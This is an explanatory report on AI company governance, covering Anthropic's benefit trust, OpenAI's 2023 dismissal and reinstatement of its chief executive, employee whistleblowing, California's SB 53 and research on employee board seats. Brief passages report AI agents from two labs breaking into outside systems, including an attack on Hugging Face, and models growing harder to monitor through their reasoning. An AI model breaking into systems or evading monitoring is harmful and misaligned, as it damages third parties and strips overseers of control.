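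The power to end the trustees' control is a reasonable way to address the weakness of a body that appoints its own members, and it also made the arrangement easier for investors to accept. Fried and Reiter later argued that this power makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The argument is strongest when the trustees have behaved badly or the structure has stopped working. But the published thresholds apply whatever the stockholders' reasons. A supermajority could use them against trustees who had neglected their duties, or against trustees who had elected directors that held back a profitable model for good reason.

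### Whether the Trust was powerless

In May 2024, before it had seen the charter, AI Lab Watch argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Nobody outside the company knew how large a supermajority the override required or who held the votes, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily have been able to reach that threshold. When The Information profiled Anthropic's leadership, at a time when the Trust controlled one board seat, it also described the size of the supermajority and the date when the Trust would gain a board majority as unspecified.

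The override could also weaken the Trust without being used, because trustees who expected stockholders to strip them of their powers might avoid choosing directors those stockholders would resent. AI Lab Watch was also suspicious of the secrecy, since it saw little reason to withhold the percentage unless it was embarrassing. It accepted that the Trust's power could have limits, since someone might need to step in if the trustees acted illegitimately.

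Delays added to the doubts. The Trust was to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment until May 2024. By then, Matheny and Christiano had both left the Trust.

Israel gave the most direct reply to the worry about Amazon and Google, telling TIME that neither company owned voting shares. They therefore could not vote for an override, however much they had invested. They could still decline to invest again. One participant in the online discussion doubted that such companies would have spent billions on a developer that might pause its work for months or years. Another replied that investors often accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough, and that these investors might have thought a pause unlikely. Neither participant had evidence of what the investors had assumed.

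The charter addressed part of the complaint about secrecy. After further study, AI Lab Watch's writer tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable" in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but acknowledged that public information did not show who held how many votes. The required separate Series A vote may have reassured people who worried about profit-seeking investors, because the 2021 backers included Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind and had long been concerned about AI's dangers.

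A second worry was that the Trust Agreement lets the company, and stockholders with a large enough stake held for long enough, take legal action to enforce the Trust's terms. AI Lab Watch first described this as a possible way to subvert the Trust. Someone independent of Anthropic then told its author that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. The author welcomed this explanation but had not verified it. Even if it is right, the known enforcers are the company and its investors. A member of the public who believed the trustees had forgotten the mission would have no evident right to sue.

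Other readers disputed the word "powerless". One asked whether anybody would call the US president powerless because Congress can override a veto. Another replied that a president would have no effective veto if a disciplined opposition held a supermajority in Congress. How the comparison applies to Anthropic depends on whether its stockholders would vote together, and that varies by issue. For example, founders and investors might disagree about a delayed launch but agree about keeping the chief executive.

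Outsiders could answer few of these questions while the main documents remained private. On October 7, 2026, three weeks before Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement, loops was still asking the company to publish the Trust Agreement and a separate Voting Agreement that might restrict whom the trustees can put on the board.

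## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

Two months after Anthropic announced its trust, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were giving up their seats, although nobody had outvoted them and no court had intervened.

Much of the evidence about those days comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. Many of the witnesses had money or reputations at stake, and they contradicted one another on several points.

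### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also took Brockman off the board, which he had chaired, but expected him to stay at the company. OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving examples, that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the board's work and that the board no longer had confidence in him.

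Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the directors predicted a seamless transition. Brockman resigned the same day. Three more people were leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Brockman said that Murati was the only manager who knew about the dismissal in advance.

By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and staff. In case they did not return, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers that day for a new company to house them and their colleagues, according to court documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

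On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Murati had used her two days in charge to press for the return of Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Sutskever, signed an open letter to the board, as Fan and Nguyen recount. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and then resigned. They also wanted two new lead independent directors and proposed Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, the former OpenAI director. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

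Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman and Brockman would return to their jobs but not to the board. Taylor would chair a new board of three, with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who kept his seat. Altman testified in 2026 that he had set conditions for coming back, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that a key one was replacing the old board with a "stable" one that "would work with me".

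### Why the directors acted

Toner testified that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, CBS News reported. The directors did not point to a single decisive incident. McCauley described repeated crises and a culture in which others had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. When she joined the board in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic that its nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and by 2023 she and her colleagues had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

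Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. Although boards do not usually approve every product, OpenAI's directors were supposed to decide whether the company's conduct served its mission, and they could not judge a release they had not heard about.

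In October 2025, Sutskever told lawyers for Musk and OpenAI how he had put the case against Altman in writing (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the directors seemed friendly with Altman. Departures from the board in 2023 changed that. After Sutskever discussed his concerns with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots as evidence.

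Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. He believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

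Most of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the accusations. For example, Sutskever wrote that Altman's previous employer, Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from another executive. Sutskever did not check it with that executive or speak to several other people whose experiences he described. He said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether they had. Looking back, he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

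One accusation about safety came from Sutskever, who had written that Altman lied to Murati about a company lawyer's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. In 2025 Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The directors had received this accusation secondhand, but Murati later repeated its substance under oath from her own experience. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026).

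Altman told the jury that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and refused to accept that the directors had fired him for lying. If he is right, better reporting to the board might have solved the problem without a dismissal, but that reporting would have relied on Altman's honesty, which the directors did not trust.

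OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about friction within the board. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed removing her with Altman, and at one point supported it, only weeks before he voted with her to remove Altman. If she had left, the board would have had two outside directors and three executives.

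### The WilmerHale review

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, to review the dismissal. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, and that the statement of November 17 accurately gave the directors' reasons. It concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They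 acted in haste, the firm found, without a full inquiry, advance warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may replace a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it. Taylor told reporters the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

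The finding about safety and the testimony about the skipped review can both be true. The directors may have had no objection to any particular model but still believed that they could not oversee safety with a chief executive whose reports they doubted. McCauley testified that they were worried about their oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". WilmerHale did not conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

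Outsiders cannot see how the lawyers weighed the accusations in Sutskever's memo. Taylor and Summers, whose committee commissioned the review, had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created new committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could help with the problem McCauley had described if employees' reports reach the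 directors without going through management first.

### Competing explanations for the reversal

The directors prepared badly, as both their critics and one of the directors, Sutskever, agree. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning and could not get specific reasons from the directors afterwards. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he suspected that jealousies had played a part. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile phoning employees and telling them that there had been "an evil coup", a claim that the board's brief statement did little to counter.

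The choice of Murati shows the same weakness. The directors appointed the person who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, apparently without making sure that she wanted him removed permanently. She then signed the employees' letter, as did Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported.

The directors had a reason for secrecy before the vote. If they had consulted Microsoft or senior staff, Altman would probably have heard and could have rallied support first. This reason no longer applied after the vote, although a detailed public explanation might have exposed Murati as a source. A fuller account might have won over some employees, but it would not have removed their other reasons for wanting Altman back.

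Money is one explanation for why employees signed the letter. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, which would let employees sell some of their shares for cash. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* cites a former employee who had signed the letter as saying that people "had millions of dollars on the line" and that colleagues kept asking how the crisis would affect the sale. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the idea that staff had acted only for money as an "outrageous claim" with "zero support". The company was defending its restructuring plans at the time, and the former employee was one anonymous signer among hundreds. Still, the share sale gives the financial explanation some force, whatever any individual thought about it.

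But a wish to protect the sale would have led employees to support any chief executive who could keep the company stable. That wish explains the demand for Altman in particular only if they thought the company's value depended on him or that too many colleagues would leave without him.

OpenAI attributes the letter to loyalty and belief in the mission. The employees wrote that the directors had undermined the mission, and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. But according to the same former employee, many signers did not trust Altman even then and thought they had to choose between signing and letting the company die.

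Sutskever's signature is the best evidence that people could sign without trusting Altman. He had recently written a long memo accusing Altman of lying, and he testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He also owned a stake in the company. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that he valued it at about $7 billion in May 2026, though he had said in his deposition that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity. The number of signatures shows how widely employees wanted the directors to back down, but not whether they signed out of loyalty, for money, or for fear that the company would collapse.

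Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He said he wanted to stop them from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's company, xAI. Without that offer, employees could still have found other jobs, since their skills were scarce, but they would have had trouble staying together with enough computing power to continue their work. The employees cited Microsoft's assurance in their letter, so it must have mattered to at least some of them.

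Microsoft also had some influence over the choice of new directors. GeekWire reported that Nadella had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, who joined in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. Legally, it could have, but the directors were trying to settle a crisis that Microsoft could make much worse.

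The board's dependence on Altman for information explains why it dismissed him better than it explains why the decision was reversed. This dependence was one of the directors' main complaints, and it left them relying on a few insiders for evidence. It may also have led them to misjudge the staff. Sutskever, the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, said he had not met Toner or McCauley often in 2023 and they did not attend every board meeting in person. But even he failed to predict how employees would react. By Monday the directors knew what the staff thought, but this did not help them.

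### How a valid vote came undone

Altman lost his job as soon as the board voted, and nothing that happened later invalidated the vote. When Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him three to one, because Altman and Brockman no longer had seats. The three directors kept the formal authority to run OpenAI but steadily lost the real authority.

The directors first lost the support of OpenAI's executives. A board can appoint an interim chief executive, but it needs one who will carry out its decision, and Murati was working to reverse the dismissal. Shear came from outside the company and had to lead executives who also wanted Altman back. At a meeting after the dismissal, those executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

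The employees then threatened to resign together. Resigning alone would have been risky, and a few resignations would have done the company limited harm. By signing one letter, the employees showed one another that nearly all of them were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving less risky. Each signature also made staying less attractive, because the company might soon have almost no staff.

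The directors could in principle have accepted OpenAI's destruction. Sutskever recalled that when the executives argued that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reasoning fits OpenAI's warning to its investors and its promise to step aside for a safer project. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought her answer was "definitely" wrong at that moment.

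Microsoft's offer weakened the case for letting OpenAI collapse. The staff's work might have slowed if they had scattered, but at Microsoft they could have continued it together with more money, and no nonprofit board could have dismissed their chief executive or withheld their models. Microsoft also had its licences, and Nadella testified that if OpenAI imploded, "it all just doesn't disappear". The directors would have kept control of a legal entity but lost their influence over the people and technology it was meant to govern.

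The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and that the other directors were much more open to the idea than he was. Toner publicly disputed this, writing that she had not arranged the call and that the other directors had not supported a merger either, according to Marketing AI Institute. The two accounts leave it unclear how seriously the board took the proposal. Sutskever said that the talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised. A merger could have given the directors a management team, but they would still have had to persuade OpenAI's staff to work for it.

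That left the directors to bargain over who would replace them. D'Angelo stayed on, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back. In exchange, the other three directors left, which ended the majority that had dismissed Altman. In its last important act, the board used its undisputed legal powers to rehire him and transfer control to a new board.

### Disagreement over what had failed

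On a podcast in 2024, Altman said that the board had had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the clip in court to suggest that the nonprofit did not really control the company. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Altman answered that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements are accurate, because the board formally made those decisions but its formal authority did not settle the outcome.

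David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs. He thought a board should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from a chief executive, or the release of a model without a required safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He estimated that Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000, and he was assuming that Molo's version of the facts was correct. His standard covers when directors should act, but not how to make a dismissal last when most of the staff can leave with the chief executive.

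Fan and Nguyen argue that the episode exposed a conflict between OpenAI's mission and its commercial arm. They propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee might have noticed a skipped review earlier and given the directors better evidence. But if it had then recommended dismissing Altman, it would have faced the same opposition from employees and the same offer from Microsoft.

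Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, infers from the crisis that mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. But other decisions by a nonprofit board might not fail in the same way. Dismissing the chief executive was the decision most likely to unite employees, managers and Microsoft against the directors, who had prepared none of the three for it. Delaying a single model for safety tests would have given most employees less reason to leave.

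Observers also disagree about whether the new board was stronger. OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever", with more directors and better rules. The former employee who described the share sale called the board "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried because the two independent directors who left after Altman's return had experience in safety and their replacements lacked the same kind of experience.

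## Employees as a check on decisions since 2024

OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in November 2023 by threatening to leave together. Employees can also resign one at a time, raise concerns inside the company, or report them to a regulator, an outside expert or the press. In some countries they can vote for directors.

Only voting for directors is a decision right. Resignations, complaints and outside reports leave the decision with the board and management, so they work only by informing someone who can act or by giving the decision-makers more to lose. They can also undermine one another. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about a decline in quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its most insistent critics.

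### Resignations and the price of criticism

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team studying how to control AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By August, nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024).

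Departing employees could not always explain why they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked them to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed but said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

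Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and allowed OpenAI to take shares back. The signature shows that the clause had reached the top of the company, though it does not prove that he had read it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce their promises to keep quiet. It may never have needed to, since anyone who valued the shares had good reason to sign and comply.

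A resignation can also reach people far outside the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on September 25, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

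Anthropic lost one researcher among thousands of staff when Coxon left, so any effect of his departure came through the public reaction. The size of that effect is hard to judge because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but it would have put pressure on the companies even if he had stayed.

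### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, shortly after the dispute over exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

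The signers argued that employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight of them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers involved nothing illegal.

The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop using or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding their shares. It also asked them to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to let employees discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, it asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other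 channels had failed.

The demand about confidential information required the most of employers, because employees would decide when the other channels had failed. The signers accepted that employees should first use an anonymous channel if an adequate one existed. Platformer criticised the signers for calling the companies reckless without offering many details. That was a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, though signers who believed confidentiality agreements bound them could hardly have supplied the details.

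### What California's SB 53 protects

California put some of these demands into law with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

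The California Legislature limited its main new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not prevent these covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or punish them for reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

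The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

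Suppose a tester at a large AI developer believes a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but her managers intend to release it anyway. She can report this through an anonymous internal channel that the company must provide. The company must update her monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share such reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused of wrongdoing.

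OpenAI's directors had no legally required quarterly briefing in 2023 and depended on Altman and a few insiders for information. Even with such briefings, the company could release a model before the next one, so an employee with an urgent concern would do better to approach a director or the attorney general directly.

If the company dismisses the tester and she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Placing this burden on the company helps employees considerably, because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

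Staff outside the covered group can still report violations of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that an employee who sees the company skip a promised test can therefore report a legal violation without having to show that 50 people might die.

LawAI also found several gaps in the Act. It does not protect outside evaluators, and it does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the public, even when danger is imminent. If few people qualify to use the anonymous reporting channel, a company can probably work out who sent a report, and nothing explicitly forbids it from trying. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, although an employee who sues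 could win more.

Winshell (2025) points out in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies for protection. One change removed contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. AI companies often hire contractors to test models, so many testers are not covered.

An employee's report also achieves little if the office that receives it cannot assess it. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, but has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law.

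Senator Chuck Grassley's federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without setting a threshold of 50 casualties. A version that he and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 would also cover contractors. Congress had passed neither bill when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August 2026.

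### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack independently.

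OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publicly describe any specific violation.

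Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

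In Wang's case, OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email rather than METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their October 8 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. By their account, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

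They also denied giving The Information material for an article about a new OpenAI model. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but the company had never raised it with them.

The role of contact with METR in the dismissals remains in dispute. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. But NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

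OpenAI and the researchers could both be partly right. A company can encourage staff to talk to an evaluator and still forbid them from sharing certain documents. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. This makes an honest mistake more plausible and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to see the researchers' messages and the rules in force at the time.

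SB 53 would have given Korbak little protection for his contact with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Balesni said he had discussed his work with directors and senior executives. The law might protect those conversations if they concerned a catastrophic risk. The three did not invoke the law in their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other OpenAI bodies.

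They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, although the company announced in November that METR would be one of its embedded assessors. They also warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Even if this is true, employees who do not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

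### What employees know and what they stand to lose

The best argument for listening to employees is that they learn about problems before directors do. Korbak, for example, had worked on why OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. A director would be unlikely to notice such a change alone. But managers may not act on what employees tell them. According to a New York Times article of September 29, 2026, which Lau and colleagues summarise, employees warned that OpenAI was not supervising its model tests closely enough, and executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

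Aghion and Tirole's model illustrates how much such knowledge could matter. In the earlier example, management was informed in 80 percent of cases and the board in 20 percent, so management's proposal prevailed over an uninformed board 64 percent of the time. If reports from employees meant the board was informed in 50 percent of cases, that figure would fall to (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 40 percent.

In the model, an informed board knows the truth, but in practice a report may be wrong. Sutskever's memo about Altman contained secondhand accusations that Sutskever had not checked. A board therefore needs time and some technical help to investigate such reports before it uses them.

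Employees also have money at stake. Suppose someone holds $2 million in shares, and that releasing a model now would raise their value by 10 percent but bring a 1 percent chance of a disaster that makes them worthless. The expected value after a release is

0.99 × $2.2 million = $2.178 million

An employee who considered only the shares would favour the release until the chance of disaster passed about 9 percent. Such an employee would ignore harm to everyone else. In this respect employees with shares have the same incentive as investors.

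Some people give up money for their principles, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Refusing could have cost both companies business.

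Dismissal is a more immediate worry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said OpenAI's human resources department officially warned him after he sent the board a memo about weak security, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denied.

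None of these cases proves retaliation. Some people who raise concerns will also break rules, and an employer must be able to dismiss them when they do. But an employee deciding whether to speak up sees only that several people who did so later lost their jobs.

Employee loyalty is harder to measure. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) gives an early count, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. About 96 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

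Fear probably does not explain the gap, since OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder signed the 2026 statement. Many employees may have disagreed with it or never considered it. OpenAI had also grown from about 700 people to roughly 10,000, many of them outside AI research. Still, OpenAI's staff were far more united when they saw a threat to the company than when some of them saw a threat to the public.

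### Would employee directors decide better?

Codetermination is a legal right of employees to elect some of a company's directors. It would give staff a vote that managers could not take away by dismissing a critic. Delaware law does not require codetermination, but a company could create something similar by giving employees a class of shares that elects directors, much as Anthropic did for its trust.

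Most of the evidence comes from Europe. A German stock corporation has a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the executives. German law used to require most such companies, whatever their size, to let employees elect a third of the board. In August 1994 Germany abolished this requirement for newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most older ones.

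In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies formed shortly before and shortly after the change. To check that other events had not caused any differences, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages or on workers' share of income. Investment did not fall and may have risen. An earlier version of the study also found less outsourcing and no clear effect on profitability.

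These results are evidence against the fear that employee directors would drive investment away, at least when they hold a minority of seats. The results are less reassuring for an AI company that must repeatedly raise billions of dollars from outside investors.

In 1991, Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or other management bodies, though their representatives could not take part in decisions to appoint or dismiss managers. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared changes at companies the law covered with changes at smaller ones. Productivity and survival rates rose slightly at the covered companies. Employees were no less likely to quit, and their pay, health and job security improved a little at most. Interviews and surveys suggested that the law had helped managers and workers share information but had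 shifted little power.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reached similar conclusions in two 2022 reviews. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* they found zero or small positive effects on workers and companies, and no effect on national economies after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s. They suggested this was partly because the laws give workers little authority. In *The German Model of Industrial Relations* they attributed the small direct effects of German employee directors to their holding only a minority of the votes. Jäger and Schoefer worked on all four publications, so the findings are not independent.

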